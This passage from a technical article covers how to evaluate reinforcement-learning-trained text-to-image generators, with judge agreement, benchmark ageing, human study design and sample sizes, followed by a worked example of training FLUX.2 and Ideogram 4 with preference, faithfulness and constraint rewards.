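| ImageReward | 54.0 | – | – |

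The annotators agreed with each other 95.3% of the time, but the selection of pairs exaggerates the gap between people and judges. Hu and colleagues dropped pairs on which people disagreed strongly or had no clear preference, which raises the human figure. They also dropped pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine models matched, which removes easy cases and lowers the judges' figures.

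The middle column matters most because a trained generator's images usually resemble the base model's. Agreement also depends on the prompts. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people on 78.5% of the benchmark's pairs from one prompt source but only 65.0% of pairs from WISE.

Later results are similar. *RubricRM* (2026) reports 70.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 67.5% for GPT-5.4, 72.7% for the open model Qwen3.5-397B and 72.0% for its own 9-billion-parameter judge. *MJ1* (2026) reports 77.0% for its trained judge, but this is an average over all four of the benchmark's tasks. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 76.3% on the same four tasks.

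An evaluator that is more accurate than another on older comparisons can be less accurate on newer ones. *RubricRM* found HPSv3 more accurate than GPT-5.4 on an earlier set of about 1,700 pairs (70.9% to 64.2%), but HPSv3 is less accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2 (60.2% to 67.5%). Hu and colleagues suspect that the cause is the familiar loss of accuracy on images from newer generators.

Random mistakes by a judge pull the win rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers the trained generator's image, towards 50%. If people prefer the trained generator on a share q of prompts and the judge matches them with probability a, whichever image is better, then

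observed win rate = a·q + (1 − a)·(1 − q)

If people prefer the trained generator's output in 60% of comparisons and the judge matches human preference 70% of the time, regardless of which generator people prefer, the measured win rate is 54%. If the judge's errors consistently favor one generator, that generator can win the evaluation even though people like it less.

### Running a judge fairly

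Many judges favour an image because of its position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good images 60% of the time. If the trained generator's image always comes first, its win rate will be 60% even if training changed nothing. Evaluators can correct for this by judging every pair in both orders, which is called *position swapping*. The trained generator then wins 60% in one order and 40% in the other, an average of 50%. A pair with conflicting verdicts counts as half a win. The two verdicts concern the same images, so they don't double the sample size.

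*Draw and Tell* (2026) randomises the sides instead, which removes position bias on average but leaves more noise in each verdict. Its other precautions are worth copying. The judge sees each pair in a fresh session with no memory of earlier pairs and isn't told which model is on which side, and a second judge from another company repeats some comparisons. To assess fine detail separately from faithfulness to the prompt, the paper uses only GenEval prompts that every compared model gets right with all four random seeds.

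Comparing images usually works better than grading them one by one. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Qwen3-VL-8B ranked 59.4% of pairs correctly when it saw both images, but only 26.5% when it graded each separately. Most of that gap probably came from equal grades, because separate grading reached 58.0% in a second result that was apparently adjusted for ties.

A judge can give different results when rerun with the same settings. *KnowVis* (2026) checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's yes/no answers against human annotations and found 94.5% agreement, but a rerun reached 91.7%. The top two generators kept their ranks, and no generator moved more than two places. Majority voting helps only a little. Hu and colleagues took nine verdicts per pair and gained about 1 percentage point with GPT and Gemini models and nothing with Qwen3-VL.

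High average agreement with people can also hide a type of question that is difficult to judge. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports that its automatic evaluation matched people on 95.3% of 365 questions. On the 117 questions that require finding specific evidence in the image, a judge that answered without first locating that evidence matched people only 68.4% of the time.

### Benchmarks that age

Detector benchmarks cost little to run and their failures are easy to trace, but their accuracy can decline as generators change. At its release, the *GenEval* (2023) benchmark agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators.

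*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the check on eight generators with 23,226 human annotations. Three people judged each image, and the majority decided whether it matched the prompt.

| Generator | GenEval score (%) | People's score (%) | People's score with expanded prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – |
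| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 95.3 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 96.7 |

GenEval's score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is 17.7 points too low. It also ranks the model behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people rank it first. One cause of this mismatch is GenEval's rule for positions, which limits how much two objects' bounding boxes may overlap and so can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table.

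*EPIC* (2026) found a similar pattern in its own generator's images. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval had failed and accepted 190. The audit covered only failures, so it didn't measure how often GenEval wrongly passed images.

Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score to 95% by using GenEval's kind of check as the reward. A generator whose images people judged correct 93.1% of the time scored only 75.4% on GenEval, so part of Flow-GRPO's gain probably came from learning to draw objects in ways the detector recognises.

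The last column matters for any before-and-after comparison because expanding the prompts with a language model raised FLUX.1-dev's human score by 22 points, more than many training runs achieve. The base model and the trained generator must therefore receive the same expanded prompts, and the evaluator must compare both images with the original prompt.

GenEval 2 replaces the saturated GenEval test with 800 prompts, each containing 3 to 10 elements (objects, attributes, counts or relations). Human judges found that the best generator got 85.3% of the elements right but only 35.8% of whole images. The automatic score, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers. This penalises a single low probability more than an ordinary average does, which suits a test where one missing element makes the whole image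 wrong. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.43 and the ordinary average is 0.63.

Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA separated images people accepted from those they rejected with an AUROC of 0.945. VQAScore, which asks one question about the whole prompt, reached 0.924 and became less accurate on generators released after the vision-language model it uses. Soft-TIFA declined less, but they warn that it may also drift in time. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image a score of 44.6, while people accepted 31.0% of that model's images, so its scores should not be read as percentages of correct images.

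### Designing a human comparison

Human comparison is the most direct evidence if the study is well designed. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed published studies and found problems with their reliability and transparency.

In a sound study, raters answer separate questions about faithfulness (which image better matches the prompt), quality (which has fewer malformed objects or other faults) and appeal (which they like more). Each question should allow a tie. Kamath and colleagues needed only the faithfulness ratings, but they also asked about quality so that raters would not mark down a faithful image for poor drawing. Raters should see the prompt for every question, or they may count requested blur as a fault.

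The same separation helps with automatic judges. *ReCAST* (2026) compares two training methods under several reward weightings. In the run that gave HPSv2 double weight, the judge preferred the new method on faithfulness for 56.6% of prompts but on aesthetics for only 46.7%. The overall win rate of 53.7% does not show the loss on aesthetics.

Blinding means that raters don't know which generator made an image. The two images in a pair should come from the same prompt and starting noise, have the same resolution, and be assigned to sides at random. People who worked on the training should not rate, because they may recognise the trained generator's style. A few control pairs with two images from the base model help catch mistakes in the setup, since neither side should win consistently.

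At least three people should judge each pair, and the report should include their agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa measures this for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each accept 90% of images, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compares each annotator with the consensus of the others and reports 94.8% accuracy and a kappa of 0.78, which are useful reference points for a judge.

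Pairs on which raters disagree should stay in the results. Hu and colleagues had good reason to remove such pairs from their benchmark for judges, which needs clear answers, but removing them from a study of generators distorts the win rate. Suppose the trained generator clearly wins 30 of 100 pairs and clearly loses 20, and raters split evenly on the other 50. Its win rate is 55% if each even split counts as half a win, but dropping those pairs would raise it to 60%.

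The study should report results for each prompt group separately. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, caution against evaluating on a single set of capabilities.

### How many prompts are enough

For a win rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A win rate of 55% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 65%. On 1,000 prompts, the margin is about 3 points, and the range of 52% to 58% excludes an even split. A developer needs about 780 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%.

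Extra raters help less than extra prompts because people who judge the same pair tend to agree. With m raters per prompt and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the judgements are worth

n·m / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, three raters on 100 prompts are worth 150 independent judgements, and twelve raters are worth only 185. Resampling whole prompts, with all their ratings, gives an interval that accounts for this correlation without having to estimate it.

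### A study with twelve evaluators

Mao and colleagues asked twelve experts to compare pairs of images separately on aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, and quality. When PickScore was the starting reward, the experts preferred the trained generator to the base model on aesthetics 72.6% of the time but found its image quality worse. With a text-rendering reward, they preferred the trained generator on alignment 77.6% of the time but slightly preferred the base model on aesthetics. A single question about overall preference could have hidden these losses in quality and aesthetics.

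The paper is inconsistent about the study's size. The main text gives 12,000 judgements, which fits twelve experts, 100 prompts and ten comparisons, or 1,200 votes per comparison. The appendix describes 100 questions with three experts each, or 300 judgements. The larger count fits the published percentages better. One of the main results is 72.4%, which matches 869 votes out of 1,200, but no whole number of votes out of 300 rounds to that figure.

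The reported 70.0% win rate on quality over ordinary Flow-GRPO is clearly above 50%. With twelve experts and 100 prompts, its margin of error is about 7 points if the correlation between experts' ratings of the same prompt (ρ) is 0.5, and 9 points if the experts always agree. However, the paper does not report confidence intervals, rater agreement or blinding. The experts also resolved inconsistent ratings by cross-checking, which can hide disagreement. The study is therefore good evidence for large differences but not for small ones.

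### The bias from choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint can score highest on the test prompts because it is better or by chance. Reporting its score on those same prompts counts any chance gain as improvement. If five checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will exceed the true value by about 1.16 standard errors on average. For a win rate near 50%, this is about 5.8 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.8 with 1,000. Checkpoints from one run usually succeed and fail on many of the same prompts, which reduces the bias.

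Ban and colleagues chose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts they used to report its win rate. This could inflate the win rate by up to 1.8 points, which is too little to explain their main result of 66.0% but matters when two variants differ by a point or two. Choosing a checkpoint with one judge also favours whatever that judge overrates, which may be one reason a second judge gave the same generator a win rate of only 57.2%.

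Developers can keep checkpoint selection from biasing the reported score by dividing the prompts before training, choosing the checkpoint on one part and reporting its score on the other. They should run the final test only once, because if they return to it after every change, they are using it for selection again.

### What a leaderboard rating means

The Elo formula for the expected win rate, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) for a lead of d points, is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. About 174 Elo points correspond to a difference of 1 in reward. A lead of 35 points gives an expected win rate of 55%, a lead of 100 gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%.

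The FLUX.2 model that Ban and colleagues trained scored 1,202 ± 13 on Arena, compared with 1,133 ± 14 for the base model. This 69-point lead implies a win rate of 60% against the base model. If the two errors are independent 95% margins, the lead is uncertain by about 19 points, so the win rate could be from 57% to 62%.

Ban and colleagues chose the checkpoint before the blind votes behind these ratings were cast, so the votes avoid the selection bias described above. They are not fully independent of the reward model, which was trained on earlier Arena votes, and some of the researchers work for Arena. If the goal is to please Arena users, this overlap is harmless, because the leaderboard measures that directly. The leaderboard is a weaker test of faithfulness or anatomy, since any bias among voters, such as a preference for attractive faces, can raise both the reward and the rating.

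### Diversity and the images that lost

The win rates and benchmark scores above don't measure diversity, so a generator could score well on them while making nearly the same picture every time. To measure diversity, the developer generates several images per prompt from different starting noise, encodes them with a vision network and averages the distances between all pairs of encodings. This network should be different from the one the reward model uses.

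Images that ignore the prompt or contain random faults also differ from one another, so a high diversity score is not always good. Comparing diversity only among images that pass a faithfulness check is safer. People can also view a grid of images from each generator and choose the more varied set.

A manual audit of the prompts on which the trained generator lost shows why it lost, by assigning each loss one main cause, such as a missing object, garbled text or the wrong style. *UniGenBench++* applied this method to 168 disagreements between its judge and people. Its reviewers first classified the disagreements independently, with a kappa of 0.84, and then settled their differences, so the categories were clear enough to use. An audit should also sample the wins, because the judge may have rewarded a fault.

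Audits can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in none of 100 randomly chosen images, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Reporting checklist

1. State the intended property, and name every reward, judge and dataset that training used.
2. For each evaluator, give its starting network, its source of human ratings and any overlap with the reward.
3. Say how the checkpoint was chosen, how many candidates there were, and whether the final prompts were new.
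4. Confirm that both generators used the same prompts, prompt expansion, starting noise, resolution and sampling settings.
5. Give the judge's exact version and instructions, its agreement with people on similar images, and the results in both orders.
6. Include a second judge from a different model family.
7. Describe the human raters, the blinding, the exact questions and the number of people per pair, and report agreement beyond chance.
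8. Report faithfulness, quality and appeal separately, with wins, ties and losses for each prompt group.
9. Give the number of prompts and a 95% interval that resamples whole prompts.
10. Report diversity, and name the network that measured it.
11. Publish the causes of a random sample of losses, with example images.

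## Worked example: training FLUX.2 with combined rewards

Ban and colleagues documented a project from a failed reward through to a public vote on the trained generator. They used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2 [dev], an open 32-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs, for 150 steps. Each step used 24 images for each of 48 prompts. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so limiting reward exploitation depended mainly on how the rewards were designed.

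They measured each version by its win rate against the base model on 1,000 held-out prompts from Arena users. Gemini 3.5 Flash judged every pair of images in both orders, using Hu and colleagues' published instructions, and GPT-5.4 judged the pairs again. A language model expanded the prompts for both generators, but the judges saw the users' original wording.

### Training on preferences alone

The first runs used a single preference reward, either the Arena reward model or PickScore. In both, the reward kept rising, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. With Gemini as the judge, the best checkpoint from the Arena run won 50.7% of comparisons with the base model, and the best from the PickScore run won 46.1%.

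Gemini's separate verdicts on faithfulness and aesthetics explain the decline. In the Arena run, aesthetics stayed at or above the base model's level, but faithfulness fell below 50% and kept falling. The generator was adding generic decoration and leaving out things specified in the prompt. Ban and colleagues had trained the Arena reward model on images with slight random changes in colour and noise to make it less sensitive to such details, but this could not train it to detect a missing object.

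The same thing had happened with smaller generators. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone. The HPSv3 score rose by 33%, but a measure of faithfulness fell by about 14%, and Gemini preferred the trained generator to the base model on only 32.9% of prompts. Combining HPSv3 with PickScore, ImageReward and UnifiedReward raised that share only to 38.2%, so adding more preference rewards did not supply the missing information.

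Arena's votes contain some information about faithfulness to the prompt, but not much. Ban, Xie and colleagues scored eleven commercial generators on how faithfully they followed 310 long prompts, each with about 30 requirements. Recraft V4 came fourth but ranked 29th on Arena, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth but ranked 15th. Across all eleven, the rank correlation between faithfulness and Arena score is about 0.64.

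### A checklist for requested content

The first repair was a rubric reward for faithfulness. Ban and colleagues took the method from *Arena-T2I Hard*, in which some questions on the checklist depend on others. For "a red cat sitting on a blue chair", the questions are:

1. Is there a cat?
2. Is the cat red? (depends on 1)
3. Is there a chair?
4. Is the chair blue? (depends on 3)
5. Is the cat sitting on the chair? (depends on 1 and 3)

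If the answer to question 1 is no, questions 2 and 5 also count as no. A picture of an empty blue chair therefore scores 2/5, or 0.4. Without this rule, a red cushion in the picture might lead the judge to answer yes to question 2, raising the score to 0.6. In a comparison on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of the time against one trained with it.

The reward also depends on the model that answers the questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues had a person answer 1,810 questions about 100 images, and Qwen3.5-27B gave the same answer 91.9% of the time. Answering yes to every question would have matched about 70% of the time, because most requirements were met. Qwen3-VL-32B answered yes too often and detected only 49% of the failures, meaning requirements that were not met. A developer should therefore check what share of failures a judge model detects as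 well as its overall accuracy. For FLUX.2, Ban and colleagues used a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

The checklist was a poor reward on its own. FLUX.2 trained only on faithfulness won 36.6% of comparisons, because its images lost detail and sometimes the requested style. Training on the checklist and the Arena reward together raised the win rate to 58.9%.

To combine the rewards, Ban and colleagues subtracted each reward's batch average from its scores, divided by its standard deviation, and added the results with equal weights. This stops the reward with the widest range of scores from dominating. The measured benefit of such normalisation is small. *Arena-T2I Hard* tested a similar method that normalised within each prompt's group. The generator trained this way beat one trained on a plain sum 51.3% of the time overall, but only 42.8% of the time on faithfulness.

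### Penalising additions only when the prompt is strict

A checklist of requested items does not penalise extra ones. One prompt called for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on preference and faithfulness rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table, perhaps because a solid toy is easier for the judge to recognise.

Ban and colleagues therefore added a constraint reward, based on questions such as whether the background is plain and whether the image contains no prominent unrequested objects. When they applied it to every prompt, it removed unwanted decoration but also harmless background detail, in one case leaving a flat white background.

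They solved this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and applying the constraint reward only to strict ones. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open, so the generator can invent a setting. About 31% of the training prompts were strict.

With the Arena reward, this gate raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2% when Gemini was the judge, but only from 55.6% to 56.1% when GPT-5.4 was. With PickScore, the gain was larger under both judges, from 52.0% to 58.1% under Gemini and from 49.9% to 61.1% under GPT-5.4.

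Two of the researchers checked the labels by classifying 400 evaluation prompts without seeing the model's answers. They agreed with the model on 77.8% of the three-way labels and on 89.5% of the strict-or-not decisions, which are the ones the gate uses. A classifier that never chose "strict" would have scored 69.5% on those decisions, and agreement beyond chance (kappa) was about 0.75. The researchers disagreed with 20 of the model's 120 "strict" labels. The constraint reward may therefore penalise additions the user would have welcomed in about one in six of the prompts that trigger it.

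### What the failures had in common

Ban and colleagues next examined 205 failures of their best generator so far and found two recurring faults. Some images contained unrequested, garbled text, such as gibberish on a napkin. Others looked like photographs even though the prompt specified another style. For example, when a prompt named the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, the generator produced a photorealistic scene, while the base model had produced an illustrated one.

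They built a detector for each fault, using the same vision-language model that answered the checklists. The text detector checks a single image for garbled, meaningless or needlessly repeated words. The style detector, used only when the prompt asks for a non-photographic style, compares the image with the base model's image for the same prompt, in both orders, and reports which looks more photographic. The comparison helps because it is hard to tell from a single image how much realism is too much.

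### Cancelling a reward without adding one

The detectors act as a veto on the preference reward. If z is an image's normalised preference score, the adjusted score is

z′ = z − v·max(z, 0)

where v is 1 if an applicable detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The total reward is

R = z′ + f + g·k

where f is the normalised faithfulness score, k is the normalised constraint score, and g is 1 for strict prompts and 0 for the rest.

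Suppose a strict prompt asks for a café table with a plain napkin, and the generator makes three images with these scores:

| Image | Preference z | Faithfulness f | Constraint k | Fault found? | Total without veto | Total with veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, gibberish on the napkin | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Yes | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Slightly plainer, clean napkin | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | No | 1.3 | 1.3 |
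| Dull, gibberish on the napkin | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Yes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

For the attractive image, z′ = 1.5 − 1 × 1.5 = 0, so its total falls from 1.7 to 0.2 and the clean image now ranks first. Passing adds nothing to the clean image's total. The dull image had no positive preference score to cancel, so its total stays the same.

Ban and colleagues compared the veto with simply adding the detector result to the total as another reward. The model trained with the veto won 63.5% of comparisons with the base model, while the one trained with the added reward won 52.6%. With PickScore as the preference reward, the figures were 57.1% and 41.9%.

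Their explanation is that an added reward gives the generator a new target to exploit. An image with no lettering passes the text check, and a flat, lifeless drawing passes the style check, so both would earn reward whatever their quality. Normalisation may make this worse. If 5% of images have a fault and the detector score is normalised like the others, a clean image gains 0.23 and a faulty one loses 4.36, which could outweigh all the other rewards. The veto, by contrast, can never subtract more than the image's own positive preference score. The experiment compared only win rates, so we can't tell from it which of these effects caused the damage.

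A weakness of the veto formula is that it normalises preference scores over the whole batch, although the general level of these scores for each prompt is arbitrary. Suppose a garbled image's normalised score is 1 point higher than a clean one's for the same prompt. If the scores are −0.5 and −1.5, the veto does nothing, and the garbled image still scores higher. If they are 2.5 and 1.5, the veto leaves the garbled image 1.5 points below the clean one. Subtracting each prompt's average score before applying the veto would remove the effect of these arbitrary levels.

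Ban and colleagues also tested applying the detectors to every prompt, whether or not they suited it. This lowered the win rate from 63.5% to 55.9% with the Arena reward but hardly changed it with PickScore. The Arena win rate probably fell because the style detector penalised realism even when users wanted a photograph.

### Different losses, same average

The detectors did not raise the average win rate. It was 64.2% without them and 63.5% with them. Which prompts the generator lost did change, however:

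| Clear losses to the base model | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Without detectors | 204 |
| With detectors | 234 |
| In both runs | 92 |

The run with detectors avoided 112 of the earlier losses but added 142 new ones. Clean text accounted for 9% of its wins, up from 3%, and faithfulness for 16%, up from 9%. These increases fit the purpose of the detectors. But two runs with identical rewards would also lose on somewhat different prompts, and Ban and colleagues did not repeat a run to measure how much the losses vary by chance.

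They then combined the two generators by averaging their LoRA corrections, which needs no further training. The averaged generator won 66.0% of comparisons. It won 56.0% on the prompts that only the run without detectors had lost, and 39.7% on the prompts that only the run with detectors had lost.

Averaging two checkpoints from the run with detectors gave 64.4%, slightly less than combining separate runs. The gap was larger with PickScore, at 62.6% compared with 56.1%. Ban and colleagues attribute the advantage of combining separate runs to their different rewards. A fairer test would also average two runs with the same rewards but different random seeds.

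### How the two judges rated each version

| FLUX.2 training (win rate, %) | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| With the gated constraint reward | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| With detectors as well | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
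| Average of the last two generators | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 percentage points. According to both judges, combining preference and faithfulness rewards works better than preference alone, and the averaged generator is the best. Most of the smaller differences are inconclusive.

The judges disagree about which preference reward works better. Gemini favours the final generator trained with the Arena reward, and GPT-5.4 favours the one trained with PickScore. Averaged over the two judges, the results are nearly equal, at 61.6% and 62.5%. It is surprising that the extra data helped so little, since the Arena reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as PickScore.

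An experiment with Gemini as the judge gives a more favourable picture. Ban and colleagues took versions of the Arena reward model from different points in its training and used each one, with the faithfulness and gated constraint rewards, to train FLUX.2:

| Human votes used | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7 |
| 100,000 | 60.7 |
| 500,000 | 61.1 |
| About 5.6 million | 64.2 |

Most of the gain came from the first 100,000 votes. The next 400,000 made no measurable difference, and the remaining 5 million added about 3 points.

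For comparison, the multi-reward recipe released with DiffusionNFT won only 29.0% under Gemini and 39.6% under GPT-5.4. That recipe combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore with stages for GenEval and rendered text. The choice of rewards therefore made a large difference even with the same training algorithm.

### A weaker start on Ideogram 4

Ban and colleagues repeated the experiment on Ideogram 4, a 9.3-billion-parameter generator that is particularly good at rendering text. It was the highest-ranked open model on Arena at the time. Training damaged its lettering, so they added a reward for rendered text to every run and used a vision-language model to read the text.

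| Ideogram 4 training (win rate, %) | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 26.6 | 33.4 | 28.5 | 40.3 |
| Preference and faithfulness | 40.1 | 52.4 | 57.9 | 45.1 |
| With the gated constraint reward | 55.3 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 52.5 |

Preference training harmed this generator much more than FLUX.2, even with the text reward, perhaps because a stronger generator has more quality that training can degrade. Adding the faithfulness and constraint rewards brought its performance back above the base model's. Ban and colleagues saw no clear signs of exploitation in the final version, so they did not add detectors.

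### The public vote

The averaged FLUX.2 generator gained 69 Elo points in blind voting on Arena, which implies a win rate of about 60%. Its win rate was 66.0% with Gemini as the judge and 57.2% with GPT-5.4. Random errors in Gemini's judgments would have pulled its figure below the human one, so the higher figure may be because Gemini models were used to choose the checkpoints and write the training questions. The Arena votes also involved different prompts and competing generators, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

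An earlier human study found a similar gap. When Ban, Xie and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and the faithfulness checklist, people preferred the result to the base model in 55.9% of 760 votes, while its win rate with Gemini as the judge was 60.9%. Gemini's win rates aren't always higher than people's, though. Against a generator trained on ImageReward, the same model won 95.5% of the time with human judges and only 77.5% with Gemini.

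The Elo gain depends partly on the base model's score, which Ban and colleagues measured at 1,133 ± 14. A separate copy of Arena's leaderboard lists what is probably the same model at 1,145 ± 4. Using that score would reduce the gain to 57 points, or a win rate of about 58%. The vote is also not enough to show that averaging the two generators helped, because the version with neither averaging nor detectors scored 1,190, only 12 points lower.

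Ideogram 4 gained about 20 points, which implies a win rate of 53% (plausible range 51% to 55%). That was enough to pass every open model on the September 4, 2026 leaderboard. By November 29, Arena (2026) listed Qwen-Image-2.1 as the best open model in its art category.

### How far the results can be trusted

The strongest evidence is for combining a preference reward with a faithfulness reward. This helped on both generators and with most combinations of judge and preference reward, and an earlier project found the same on two other base models. The evidence for the finer design choices is weaker because each training run used a single random seed, and another seed might reverse a difference of 1 or 2 points.

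The gains were also smaller on unfamiliar prompts. On 791 prompts from Hu and colleagues, the averaged generator won 60.1%, down from 66.0% on Arena prompts. The gated constraint reward raised the win rate only from 55.6% to 56.3%, though this was still much higher than the 46.7% with the added detector reward. Ban and colleagues suggest that these prompts are simpler and leave less room for improvement.

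Nobody checked the faithfulness questions by hand. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, overall rankings of the eleven commercial generators based on checklists from two language models had a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation averaged only 0.68 for individual prompts. The lower figure matters more because training compares images made from the same prompt, so a sample of the questions would have been worth auditing.

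A filter also removed training and test prompts that were very short, relied on obscure names or were not in fluent English. Training on 100,000 unfiltered prompts gave a result 3.6 points worse, but because the test prompts were filtered too, the judges' win rates provide little evidence of how the model handles prompts in other languages. In two places, the paper's text reports larger gains than its tables imply: 7.1 points rather than 5.3 for the constraint reward, and 10.9 rather than about 7.5 for the check on when to use the detectors.

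All six researchers list Arena as an employer. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, according to its *FAQ*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this business had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Arena therefore benefits if people believe that its votes are good training data and that its leaderboard measures real progress. Voters did not know which generator made each image, which limits possible bias in the votes but not in the choice of experiments to publish.

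Outsiders can test part of the recipe because PickScore is public and Ban and colleagues are releasing 1,000 of their training prompts. Trained with only those prompts and PickScore, their averaged generator won 61.5% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 60.4% of those judged by GPT-5.4, close to the results with the full set of 10,000 prompts.
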